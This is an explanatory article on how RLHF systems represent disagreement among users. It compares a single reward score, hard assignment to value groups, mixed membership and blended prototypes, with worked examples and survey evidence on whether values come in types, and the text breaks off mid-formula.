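# Hard Group Assignment and Mixed Membership in Modeling Whose Values an AI Serves

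## What does it mean to place a person in a value group, wholly or in part?

People disagree about what makes a good answer from an AI assistant. One person wants a blunt verdict on a business plan and another wants encouragement. An assistant that learns from people's judgments has to represent that disagreement, and its designers have three broad ways to do it. Under hard assignment, they place each person in exactly one group and use that group's values for everything the person asks. Under mixed membership, a person belongs to several groups in stated proportions, so different answers can reflect different groups. The third option drops groups and gives each person a user embedding, a list of numbers that marks their position in a continuous space of preferences.

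A value group is a set of people whose choices follow a common pattern. It can match a demographic label such as age, country or religion, but often nobody defines the groups in advance, and an algorithm finds them from similarities in people's choices. Statisticians developed most of the mathematics before chatbots existed, for medical diagnosis, genetic ancestry and opinion surveys, and AI researchers have adopted it with fairly small changes.

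### How an AI learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it to give answers that suit people, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

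Some comparisons have little to do with values. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is Jacob Zuma. The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The person comparing them preferred the second. A single score works well in such a case because nearly everybody who knows the facts would choose the same answer.

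The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If x is the prompt and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a single score has no absolute meaning. To fit the model, developers search for the scoring function that makes the observed choices most probable. In the simplest version, this is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, which are the language model's numerical summary of each text.

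Training against the score needs a brake. A model that chases the score without limit drifts into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under this penalty has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

In this formula, π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method has the same difficulty when people disagree, because it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

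### What one shared score leaves out

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 30% prefer B. The fitted score gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favor of A. A system that only maximizes the score then gives A to everyone, including the 30% who prefer B. The size of the majority hardly matters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split, where pure score maximization still yields the majority's answer every time.

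The gap of 0.85 also fits two different populations. In one, every person is torn and would pick A on seven days out of ten. In the other, 70 people out of a hundred always want A and 30 always want B. Liu and colleagues observe that the standard formula assumes all annotators (the people who do the comparing) share one preference mechanism, which amounts to assuming the first population. The loss of information is clearest when preferences split evenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. The fitted scores come out nearly equal, as if neither user cared about tone, though both do.

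The penalty in training changes these numbers without solving the problem. In the 70/30 case, with β = 1 and a starting model equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, a setting Xiao and colleagues tried, that share rises to 99.98%. If the starting model instead writes B 90% of the time, the trained model writes A only about 21% of the time even with β = 1, although most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues trace the distortion to the starting model and propose a different penalty that makes the trained model's answers match the split in the reward model.

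Matching the split in users' preferences is reasonable for some purposes, but it is a poor aim for an assistant that answers one person at a time. If 70% of users firmly want A and 30% firmly want B, a model that writes A at random 70% of the time gives a user the answer they want with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always writing A would satisfy 70% of users, and doing better than 70% requires some information about who is asking.

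A modest fix gives each annotator a reliability number c, small for careless annotators and large for careful ones, and predicts choices with σ(c · gap). Liu and colleagues note that one number per person is restrictive, because someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. A more basic limit is that for every positive c, the formula still has the person leaning towards A, and c changes only how consistently they do so. The formula can therefore represent noise, but not someone who understands the question and wants B.

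Pooling everyone's comparisons does not yield a neutral human preference either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that the single score reflects an aggregation rule that depends on who supplied the comparisons and how the developers fitted the model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that this rule resembles a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns points for every rival it beats on every ballot. Other researchers have proved that one reward function cannot represent a sufficiently divided population, but the arithmetic above is enough to motivate the alternatives.

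### Five ways to represent a person

All the alternatives use K groups, numbered k = 1 to K. Group k has its own reward function rₖ, and a typical member gives answer y with probability Pₖ(y). A user u gives the answers y₁, y₂ and so on to J questions.

Hard assignment is a lookup. A function f sends each user to one group, and the user inherits that group's scores:

rᵤ(x, y) = rₖ(x, y), with k = f(u).

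*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sets the problem up this way, with N annotators, K clusters and a mapping f from annotators to clusters. It uses clusters because a separate reward model for every user is too much to learn and a single model for everybody is too crude. Within each cluster, the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) likewise writes one Bradley–Terry model per "human type", each with its own reward function. The mapping need not come from a questionnaire. The algorithm in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alternates between refining the assignment of users to clusters and refining each cluster's reward model. Whatever method produces the assignment, the system treats it as a fact about the user once it is final.

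A finite mixture keeps the assumption that each person truly belongs to one group and admits that the system does not know which. It assigns probability πₖ to group k, and the chance of a whole set of answers is

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ · ∏ⱼ Pₖ(yⱼ).

For each group k, the model multiplies together the chances that a user in that group would give each answer, then averages these products over the groups. Social scientists have used this model, called latent class analysis, since the 1950s.

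Mixed membership swaps the order of the two operations. User u has a vector of proportions gᵤₖ that are non-negative and sum to one, and

P(y₁, …, y_J) = ∏ⱼ Σₖ gᵤₖ · Pₖ(yⱼ).

A mixed membership model averages over groups separately for each question. White and Murphy (2016), in *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data*, describe the model as a sequence of random draws. The first draw sets the person's proportions. Then, for each question, the model draws a group according to those proportions and an answer from that group's distribution for that question. The same person can thus answer one question as a member of P and the next as a member of Q.

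The oldest version of this, from 1978, is the grade-of-membership model. Its authors, Woodbury, Clive and Garson, had medical classification in mind, where a patient's symptoms may fit several textbook conditions in part. The groups in it are "extreme profiles", reference points that few real people match completely. *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* (2021) writes the model for survey data with one proportion vector per person and one hidden indicator per question, which records the profile behind that answer. Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012), in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses*, applied it to nineteen questions about core political values that 279 Americans had answered in full in 1983. They connect it to an older theory in political science, on which people answer a pollster by sampling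 from the various considerations they carry around, so that the same person can answer the same question differently on two occasions. (Their illustration of a mixed citizen, "24% conservative and 86% liberal", adds up to 110%, which the model does not permit.)

Latent Dirichlet allocation has the same structure but was developed for text. Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced it in 2003 to model a document as a mix of topics, with each word coming from one of them. In a survey, the respondent replaces the document and the answers the words. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one, describes how the proportions vary from person to person.

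However, a model's name does not guarantee that it treats individuals as mixed. *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* (Munro and Ng, 2020) uses the method to study economic beliefs. In its model for a single survey, the mixed proportions describe an observed group, such as the residents of a Republican-leaning county. Each resident has one hidden belief type, which governs all of their answers. For individuals, this is a finite mixture in which the prior probability of each type depends on where the person lives. Such a model's assumptions about people depend on whether it assigns a hidden type to each person or to each answer.

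A blend of prototypes combines scores where mixed membership combines probabilities. A prototype is one of a small number of reference value profiles, and the user's reward function is a weighted average of theirs:

rᵤ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵤₖ · rₖ(x, y), with every wᵤₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wᵤₖ = 1.

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the blended scores into choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses weights of this kind over several reward dimensions, along with a temperature that controls how strongly score differences affect a choice. When scores are blended, a person weighs all the prototypes' concerns in every choice, whereas under mixed membership they can switch between groups from one question to the next.

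A free user embedding has no groups at all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) sets out the version known as LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025:

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ.

The vector e(x, y) is a numerical summary of the prompt and answer. The matrix V holds K directions in which rewards can vary. All users share V, but each has their own weight vector wᵤ. The formula resembles a blend of prototypes, except that the weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, and a column of V need not correspond to anything a real person values. This makes the model more flexible, but a user can't interpret a weight of −1.3 on direction 4, whereas they could understand and dispute a description such as "mostly like group P".

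Hard assignment is a special case of mixed membership. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026) calls a person "pure" if one of their membership proportions is 1 and the rest are 0, and "mixed" otherwise. If everyone is pure, mixed membership reduces to an ordinary finite mixture. If each person's group is also known with certainty, the finite mixture reduces to hard assignment.

### Being unsure about a person, and a person being mixed

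The weights 0.6 and 0.4 can mean that the user belongs to only one of two groups, to which the system gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, or that the user belongs partly to both. These meanings are easy to confuse. Erosheva and Fienberg (2011), in *Mixed Membership Models*, explain the difference through ancestry. A person of one-quarter European and three-quarters Asian ancestry has genes from both populations, whereas a person with a 25% chance of being European and a 75% chance of being Asian has only one origin, which is not yet known.

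If a person belongs to a single hidden group, uncertainty about which one should shrink as they answer more questions, until one probability is close to 1. If the probabilities are still 60/40 after fifty answers, the model is probably wrong. White and Murphy observe that, in finite mixtures generally, analysts treat a case's membership as uncertain and may suspect a poor fit when the case has a real chance of belonging to several components. Under mixed membership, however, a stable 60/40 split is a good result, and a system can be highly confident of it.

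A system can also be unsure about a blend. *The Missing Coefficients* represents this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution over the weights, which it updates as the user makes choices. The distribution's mean is the best guess at the blend, and its spread shows how uncertain that guess is. The initial distribution gives every reward dimension the same expected weight, so a new user has the same mean as a user whose many past choices show an even blend. Only the spread distinguishes the two users, and a system that stores only the mean cannot tell them apart.

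### Two groups and two questions

In a small example with two questions, group P picks answer A 90% of the time on each question, and group Q picks it 20% of the time. A user has weights of 0.6 for P and 0.4 for Q.

For a single question, the finite mixture and mixed membership models both predict A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A researcher who collected one comparison from each of a million such users could not tell which model was right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Pairwise choices are still useful when the groups' habits are already known, as in this example, because several choices by the same person carry information that isolated choices do not.

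The two models give different probabilities that the user picks A both times. If the user has one hidden group, summing over the groups gives 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.486 + 0.016 = 0.50. If each answer draws a group afresh, the two answers are independent once the weights are known, and the probability is 0.62² = 0.38. The models also differ on the share of users who give one A and one B, which is 24% under the finite mixture and 47% under mixed membership.

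The two models also differ in how the first answer affects the forecast for the second question. Under the finite mixture, if the user picks A on the first question, the probability of group P rises from 0.60 to 0.54/0.62 = 0.87, and the forecast rises from 0.62 to 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.81. If the user picks B, the forecast falls to 0.31. Under mixed membership with known weights, the forecast stays at 0.62 in either case, because a group is drawn independently for each question.

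| Representation of the user | A on one question | A on both | A next, after one A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assignment to P | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Finite mixture | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Mixed membership, weights known | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Blend of the two groups' scores, weights known | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Hard assignment rounds the weight of 0.6 up to 1, so its forecasts are the most confident in the table. The table has no row for a free user embedding because an embedding has no groups for the weights 0.6 and 0.4 to refer to. Its prediction would depend on the numbers fitted to the user's choices.

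The phrase "weights known" matters because in practice the system has to infer a user's proportions, and the first answer then changes the forecast for the next one under mixed membership too. Let g be the user's share of P. The chance of A on any question is then 0.2 + 0.7g, and if g averages 0.6 over the population with variance V, the chance of A on both questions is 0.62² + 0.49V. If everybody has the same 60/40 blend, V = 0 and the formula gives the 0.38 in the table. If everybody is wholly P or wholly Q, V = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the formula gives the finite mixture's 0.50. A population whose shares are spread evenly enough to give V = 0.12 falls between the two, and one A raises the forecast for the next question from 0.62 to 0.71. The variance of the shares therefore determines where a population lies on a continuous range between the two models.

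Blending scores gives yet another answer. Group P's score gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favor of A, and group Q's is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The weighted average is 0.76, which gives A a probability of σ(0.76) = 0.68. Gruhl and Erosheva (2014) describe the general pattern in *A Tale of Two (Types of) Memberships*. Mixed membership takes an arithmetic mean of the groups' probabilities, while blending scores, which they call partial membership, takes a normalized geometric mean.

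The mixed membership prediction of 0.62 and the blended-score prediction of 0.68 are close, but the gap widens when a group has very firm views. If group P picks A 99.9% of the time and nothing else changes, mixed membership rises only to 0.68, while the blend of scores rises to 0.97. Gruhl and Erosheva show that in the limit, where P always picks A, any share of P forces the blended prediction to 1. A designer who blends reward functions therefore gets a model in which one prototype's absolute rule determines the answer for everyone with any share of that prototype, whether or not the designer intended it. Whether this is a fault depends on the value. If part of someone's outlook is a flat refusal to eat meat, a recipe assistant probably should not average it away, but a group's near-unanimous taste for bullet points should not override the rest of a person's profile.

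Gruhl and Erosheva choose between the two kinds of blending based on how the data came about. They describe basketball players by season-long statistics, and they prefer to blend on the scale of scores because each statistic already averages over many games. They think mixed membership suits records of individual actions, where a player could act as one type now and another type later. Choices between AI answers are individual actions, which counts in favor of mixed membership. But a person can also be drawn to two sets of values within a single judgment, as a blend of scores describes. We cannot tell from the formulas alone which account is true of people.

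### Mixed membership as a very large finite mixture

In a 1994 book, Manton, Woodbury and Tolley held that the finite mixture model is a special case of the grade of membership model, and Haberman suggested the opposite in a review a year later. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard, 2007) shows how both could be right. With the same number of groups, the finite mixture is the special case in which each person belongs wholly to one group. But any mixed membership model with K groups and J questions can be rewritten as a finite mixture with K^J groups, subject to constraints.

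In the two-question example, four classes can replace groups P and Q. Members of PP answer both questions as P would, members of PQ answer the first as P and the second as Q, and QP and QQ follow the same pattern. The classes have probabilities 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which are the products of 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of picking A twice is then 0.36 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.24 × 0.18 + 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.38. This is the mixed membership figure, even though every user in this model belongs to exactly one class and stays there.

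The two forms assign the same probability to every possible set of answers, so no amount of data on those questions can favor one over the other, as Erosheva and colleagues state explicitly. If a mixed membership model predicts people's choices well, it does not follow that people really are blends, because a model with a great many sharply separated types would have predicted them equally well. In the ancestry example, the genes provide an independent fact, but there may be no such fact for values, or at least none in the record of choices.

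The theorem does not show that a small number of groups will do, though. A designer who sorts people into two classes gets 0.50, where the four-class mixture gives 0.38. The number of classes can also become very large. Erosheva and colleagues analyzed sixteen yes-or-no questions on disability among elderly Americans, and their statistical criteria favored nine profiles for the basic model. The equivalent finite mixture has 9^16 classes, close to two quadrillion. Nobody could estimate that many classes separately or describe them to the people in them. The mixed membership form needs 144 response probabilities and nine numbers for the distribution of the shares, so it is a far shorter description of people, even if it is no truer.

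The constraints in the theorem also show that mixed membership, in its basic form, assumes people switch between groups at random. In the example, PQ and QP must have the same probability. White and Murphy give the general condition that, before any answers come in, a person's chance of drawing a given profile is the same for every question. But a user might always judge as P on questions about work and always as Q on questions about family. With equal numbers of each, the model would give the user a share of one half in each group and predict A with probability 0.55 on every question. The correct probabilities are 0.90 for work questions and 0.20 for family questions. To produce them, the weights would have to depend on the question as well as the person.

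## Do people's values come in types or in degrees?

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the population contains any. Suppose people differ only in how much they value tradition over novelty, and that they are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm set to find two groups splits them at 0.5, into groups centered on 0.25 and 0.75. The variance is 1/12 in the whole population and 1/48 within each half, so the split removes 75% of it. That reduction doesn't show that there are two kinds of people, since the population has no gap anywhere on the scale, but a developer could easily read it that way. The split also separates people at 0.49 and 0.51, who have nearly the same values, and groups those at 0.49 with those at 0.01.

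A bell-shaped population gives much the same result. Splitting it into two groups removes 64% of the variance, and the boundary runs through the middle, where people are most concentrated, so hard assignment separates many people whose values are nearly identical.

Finding a significant difference between the two groups does not show that values come in types, because the algorithm picked the groups to be far apart on the scale being tested. In a sample of 100 people from the even scale, the gap between the group averages would be about 17 times its standard error, far above the usual threshold for significance. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that analysts who find groups and test them on the same data will report too many false differences, even in a homogeneous population.

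Published typologies also vary a good deal in how many groups they contain. *A Latent Class Analysis of Personal Values in Young Adults* reports two classes among 1,308 undergraduates. The Pew Research Center sorted American voters into eight groups in 2011, and Gross and Manrique-Vallier note that its four earlier reports had used somewhat different typologies. These projects asked different people different questions, so their counts need not agree. The more basic problem is that a standard latent class analysis compares models with different numbers of classes, such as two, three or four, but doesn't test whether a continuum would fit better.

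### Looking for a boundary

Psychologists developed taxometric analysis to judge whether a trait varies only by degree or has a hidden boundary that separates a distinct type (a "taxon") from everyone else.

One of its procedures, "mean above minus below a cut", needs two measures of the same trait. The researcher ranks people on the first measure and cuts the ranking at some point. They then subtract the average second-measure score below the cut from the average above it, and repeat this for other cuts. On the evenly filled scale, with accurate measures, the difference is the same wherever the cut falls. A cut at 0.5 gives averages of 0.75 and 0.25, and a cut at 0.9 gives 0.95 and 0.45, so the difference is 0.5 both times. If instead half the population scores 0 and the other half scores 1, the difference peaks at the boundary between the two types. It is 1 there, but only 0.56 when the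 cut isolates the top 10%.

Real measures are noisy, and lopsided answers can bend a curve into something that resembles a peak. Researchers therefore compare the real curve with simulated ones. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* describes how. The researchers generate two artificial populations of 100,000 people, one with categories and one with a continuum, and give both the skew and correlations of the real data. They draw 100 samples from each, every one the size of the real sample, and run the same procedure on all of them. Finally they measure how far the real curve lies from the simulated curves of each kind and combine the two distances:

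CCFI = distance from continuum / (distance from continuum + distance from categories).

CCFI stands for comparison curve fit index. If the real curve lies 0.02 from the continuum's curve and 0.06 from the categories' curve, the index is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. An index well below 0.5 favors a continuum, one well above 0.5 favors categories, and one close to 0.5 is inconclusive.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from 183 articles that used this index. Findings that favored a continuum outnumbered those that favored categories five to one. The studies covered 17 subject areas, and the overall evidence did not support categories in any of them. Studies of mental disorders were no more likely to find categories than studies of ordinary personality differences. Repeated testing continued to support six candidates for real categories,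 including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

Haslam and colleagues also collected 185 findings from 96 articles that had not used the index. After adjustment for subject area, studies that used the index, with its simulated comparisons, were 4.88 times more likely to find a continuum than those that did not. The researchers infer that many of the types reported earlier are spurious.

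The meta-analysis covers personality and mental disorders, so it bears on values mostly by analogy. The pooled studies closest to values concern subjects such as religious fundamentalism, racial prejudice and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate other people). Denson, Iyer and Lickel reported in 2010 that explicit prejudice varies by degree, and Beller and Bosse reported the same of Machiavellianism in 2017. The method is another reason for caution, because taxometric procedures usually look for one boundary on one trait, and people could vary smoothly on each of ten values and still cluster around a few combinations of them.

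Evidence on combinations of political attitudes is less direct. If Americans came in a few political types, their opinions on different issues should be closely linked, and most disagreement should lie between groups. *Public Ideological Polarization* (Pattison, 2025) analyzes three decades of American opinion data from the General Social Survey. Polarization, measured as the variance along the single direction in which opinions differ most, rose on most topics, mainly because people disagreed more on individual issues. Tighter links between issues contributed less, except on questions about race. Diverging opinions between demographic groups explained very little of the rise, and opinion often varied as much within a party as in the whole public. On government spending, Republicans were more divided among themselves than Americans in general. Party and demographic labels therefore do not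 identify distinct political types, though there may still be types that cut across both.

### Profiles in opinion surveys

Mixed membership models can represent both types and degrees. With two profiles, a person's proportions mark a point on the line between them, and with four they mark a point in a tetrahedron. The useful question is then whether people gather at the corners, which represent pure profiles, or spread through the interior. The Dirichlet distribution's concentration parameter, α₀, describes this. The variance of membership shares across people is 1/(1 + α₀) of what it would be if everyone belonged wholly to one profile. An α₀ near zero therefore means nearly pure types, and a large α₀ means that everyone has much the same blend.

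Gross and Manrique-Vallier estimated α₀ at about 0.77 for their 279 Americans, so the variation is 57% of the maximum. They tried two to five profiles and chose three. Two of these, which they label conservative and liberal, account for 98% of the answers, and the third consists mostly of "can't decide" answers.

On many questions of value, even pure examples of the two main profiles differ only in degree. The profiles probably share the same most likely answer on 14 of the 19 questions. For example, a pure liberal would agree with probability 0.89 that society has a responsibility to ensure equal opportunity, and a pure conservative with probability 0.82. Pure liberals and pure conservatives disagree most clearly over whether hard work almost always pays off, whether people who fail have only themselves to blame, and whether unequal chances are a big problem in the United States. Gross and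 Manrique-Vallier observe that these are beliefs about how things are more than about how they should be.

Draca and Schwarz (2018), in *How Polarised are Citizens?*, applied latent Dirichlet allocation to 82,338 survey responses collected between 1989 and 2010 in 17 countries in Europe and North America. The respondents had answered 29 questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration, the role of government and confidence in institutions. They chose a model with four types: Liberal Centrist, Conservative Centrist, Left Anarchist and Right Anarchist. "Anarchist" here means having low confidence in institutions, so the types differ in that confidence as well as on the left–right scale. In the United States, the combined share of the two anarchist types rose from around 30% in the early survey wave to 50% in the 2005–2009 wave.

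Draca and Schwarz also measured how concentrated each person's mixture is on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of about 0.75, which is fairly high but still allows for real mixing. If their measure works like an ordinary Gini coefficient rescaled for four types, a person would score about 0.75 if they were 62% one type and 38% another, or 81% one type with the rest spread evenly. The shares also predict behavior outside the questionnaire. Someone with a 50% share in either anarchist type was 38% more likely than average to vote for a populist party, even after the researchers controlled for where people placed themselves between left and right.

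The strongest evidence for nearly pure types comes from *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva, 2015), which analyzed how 11,872 Europeans ranked policies on illegal drugs, alcoholism and AIDS in 1990. Three profiles reflected opinions about policy, favoring punishment (32% of membership), information campaigns (31%), and rehabilitation and research (15%). The researchers added two more by hand, one for people who ranked at random and one for people who followed the printed order, and these made up the remaining fifth or so. The estimated α₀ was only 0.16, which corresponds to 87% of the maximum variation. Even so, about a quarter of respondents mixed profiles substantially.

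One 40-year-old Spanish woman gave top priority to punishing dealers and penalizing users when asked about drugs. On AIDS, she chose punishing risky behavior and isolating patients. But on alcoholism, her top priorities were information and rehabilitation. In the mixed-membership model, she is 63% punitive and 37% informational. Hard assignment would classify her as punitive on every topic and misjudge her views on alcohol. Her priorities change by topic, much like those of the imagined user with separate values for work and family, and the proportions don't record that for her either.

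Partial membership can also limit the effect of careless answers. A 68-year-old British man ranked the drug policies in the order they appeared on the card but gave considered rankings on the other two topics. The model assigns him 66% to the rehabilitation group and 34% to the printed-order group, which keeps most of the uninformative ranking out of the estimate of what supporters of rehabilitation want.

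When Wang and colleagues fitted each topic separately, the punitive profile had a share of 36% for drugs, 32% for alcohol and 5% for AIDS. If the profile described a type of person, its share should not fall this much when the topic changes. It seems more accurate to call it a way of answering questions that many people use on some topics and few use on others.

The number of profiles is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose it by fitting models to a random half of the respondents and scoring them on the other half. Five profiles scored best on one random split and four on two others, including the two handmade profiles each time. In Gross and Manrique-Vallier's data, two profiles did better on a formal criterion than the three they kept. All three studies compared only models with different numbers of profiles, so a small α₀ shows that people lie near the corners the model has found,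 but it doesn't show that a model without corners would fit worse.

### Preferences about AI answers

Surveys of political opinion may be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a small set of preferences underlying people's choices between AI answers. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and kept 18,319 single-exchange comparisons in English that had a clear winner. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggested reasons why the visitor might have preferred each winning answer, which produced 4,469 distinct labels. GPT-4o then merged similar labels into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, which together cover more than 89%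 of the original labels.

As a check, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons and picked plausible reasons for the choice from a list. More than 70% of the time, they selected the reason GPT-4o had generated, and 8% of the time they selected "other reasons". The categories therefore seem to be a reasonable vocabulary for explaining choices.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say their result covers 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure measures coverage of labels. The analysis did not follow individual visitors from one comparison to the next, so it could not measure how much they differ. The most common categories were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), which nearly everyone wants. People could agree on most of the 21 categories and differ on two or three, or some categories could be opposite ends of one dimension, as thoroughness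 and conciseness often are. The number of dimensions along which users disagree could also be higher than 21.

The mix of reasons also depended on the topic. Humor and engagement mattered little in conversations about computer science but more in those about the arts and humanities. Some of the apparent differences between users may therefore come from the questions they ask.

### Why more dimensions need more groups

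Groups become a much worse approximation of people's values as the number of dimensions grows. If people are spread evenly along one scale, dividing it into K equal groups leaves only 1/K² of the variance within groups, so four groups account for 94% of it. If people differ on two independent scales, splitting each in half takes four groups, and doing the same for d scales takes 2^d.

| Independent dimensions | Variance removed by the best two groups | Groups if every scale splits in two (removes 75%) | Groups if every scale splits in four (removes 94%) |
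|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 38% | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 15% | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 21 | 3.6% | about 2 million | about 4 trillion |

Groups with more efficient shapes than boxes can reduce these totals, but not by enough to change the pattern. Information theory shows that with ten dimensions, any arrangement needs at least about 175 groups to remove 75% of the variance. Correlations between dimensions reduce the totals much more. If people who like long answers also like formal ones, the two scales partly measure the same thing, and a population whose differences lie mostly along one line needs only a few groups.

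Blending avoids most of this growth. Two prototypes at the ends of a line can represent everybody between them, three can represent everybody in the triangle they form, and d dimensions need only d + 1 prototypes. Ten dimensions therefore need 11 prototypes, compared with 1,024 groups. The prototypes must lie far enough out to enclose the whole population, so some of them may resemble nobody in it.

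### Groups without natural boundaries

Even if values are continuous, groups can be a useful approximation. Suppose each user's position on the evenly filled scale is their probability of answering yes to a certain kind of question. Knowing which half of the scale a user is in lets a system estimate their position about as accurately as averaging eight of their answers would. This is valuable for a new user who has given no answers, provided the system can reliably learn their group some other way. A developer can also read a description of four groups and notice that one makes no sense, which is hard to do with thousands of individual positions. Bi and colleagues also defend groups as readable approximations of something more complicated, but add that the cut points may be unstable and that people close to a boundary may be very similar.

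A group can also be real to its members without being a cluster in the data. People join parties and churches, defend them, and may want an assistant to know that they belong. Draca and Schwarz draw on this idea when they measure polarization by combining people's identification with their own group and their alienation from others. However, they calculate both from the estimated types, and they, not the respondents, came up with the name "Left Anarchist". The argument from identity supports groups that people choose for themselves much more than it supports clusters that an algorithm finds and a researcher names.

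I think the best argument for groups is that somebody has to check whether the system works for everyone, which would be true even if values were perfectly continuous. Bi and colleagues point out that a high average score can hide poor results for a small part of the population. An auditor needs defined groups of people to find those results. The auditor can compare error rates for older and younger users, or for speakers of different languages, without assuming that the members of each group share their values. The system itself doesn't have to use these groups. It could give every user a position in a continuous space and still report its errors by group.

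## How does sorting users into separate groups work, and when does it pay?

A developer who wants to sort users by their choices needs to know who belongs to each group to fit its reward model, but also needs the reward models to place users in groups. Expectation-maximization (EM), a method statisticians have used since the 1970s to fit models with hidden categories, gets around this by alternating between the two tasks.

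### Fitting groups and reward models together

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a strict version of EM. The developer picks the number of groups, K, and starts with K reward models that differ at least slightly. In the first step, the system works out how probable each user's choices are under each model, and the user joins the group whose model makes them most probable:

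group of user u = the k that maximizes ∏ⱼ σ(rₖ(xⱼ, chosen answer) − rₖ(xⱼ, rejected answer)).

In the second step, the system refits each group's reward model on the comparisons made by its current members. It repeats the two steps until hardly anyone changes group.

Suppose a user has made five choices. The first model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the second assigns them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The products are 0.121 and 0.038, so the user joins the first group, even though the second model predicted two of the five choices better. Standard EM, which fits a finite mixture, would keep the uncertainty by weighting this user's comparisons 0.76 towards the first model and 0.24 towards the second, assuming groups of equal size.

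If each refit is exact, neither step can make the observed choices less probable overall, so the procedure eventually settles on a grouping. That grouping can be poor, because a bad start can lead to groups that neither step can improve. Developers usually run the procedure from several starting points and keep the best result.

The more two groups disagree, the fewer choices a system needs to see to place a user. Groups P and Q from the earlier example pick answer A 90% and 20% of the time. If the groups are equally large and the system already knows these rates, it puts 15% of users in the wrong group after one choice, 7% after three, and 0.4% after ten. If P and Q disagree on only one comparison in ten, the system needs about a hundred choices to get the error down to 0.4%. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their procedure on three sets of 60 simulated users, played by GPT-4 and drawn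 equally from two groups. It had placed everyone correctly after four rounds.

### What one reward costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward serves a group. To illustrate the idea, suppose that 80% of people belong to P and 20% to Q. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns the average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is 0.14 away from P's true probability of 0.9 and 0.56 away from Q's of 0.2. With two groups, each group's error is the distance between the groups (here 0.7) multiplied by the other group's share of the population.

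The formal result expresses this in terms of the reward models' parameters:

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D.

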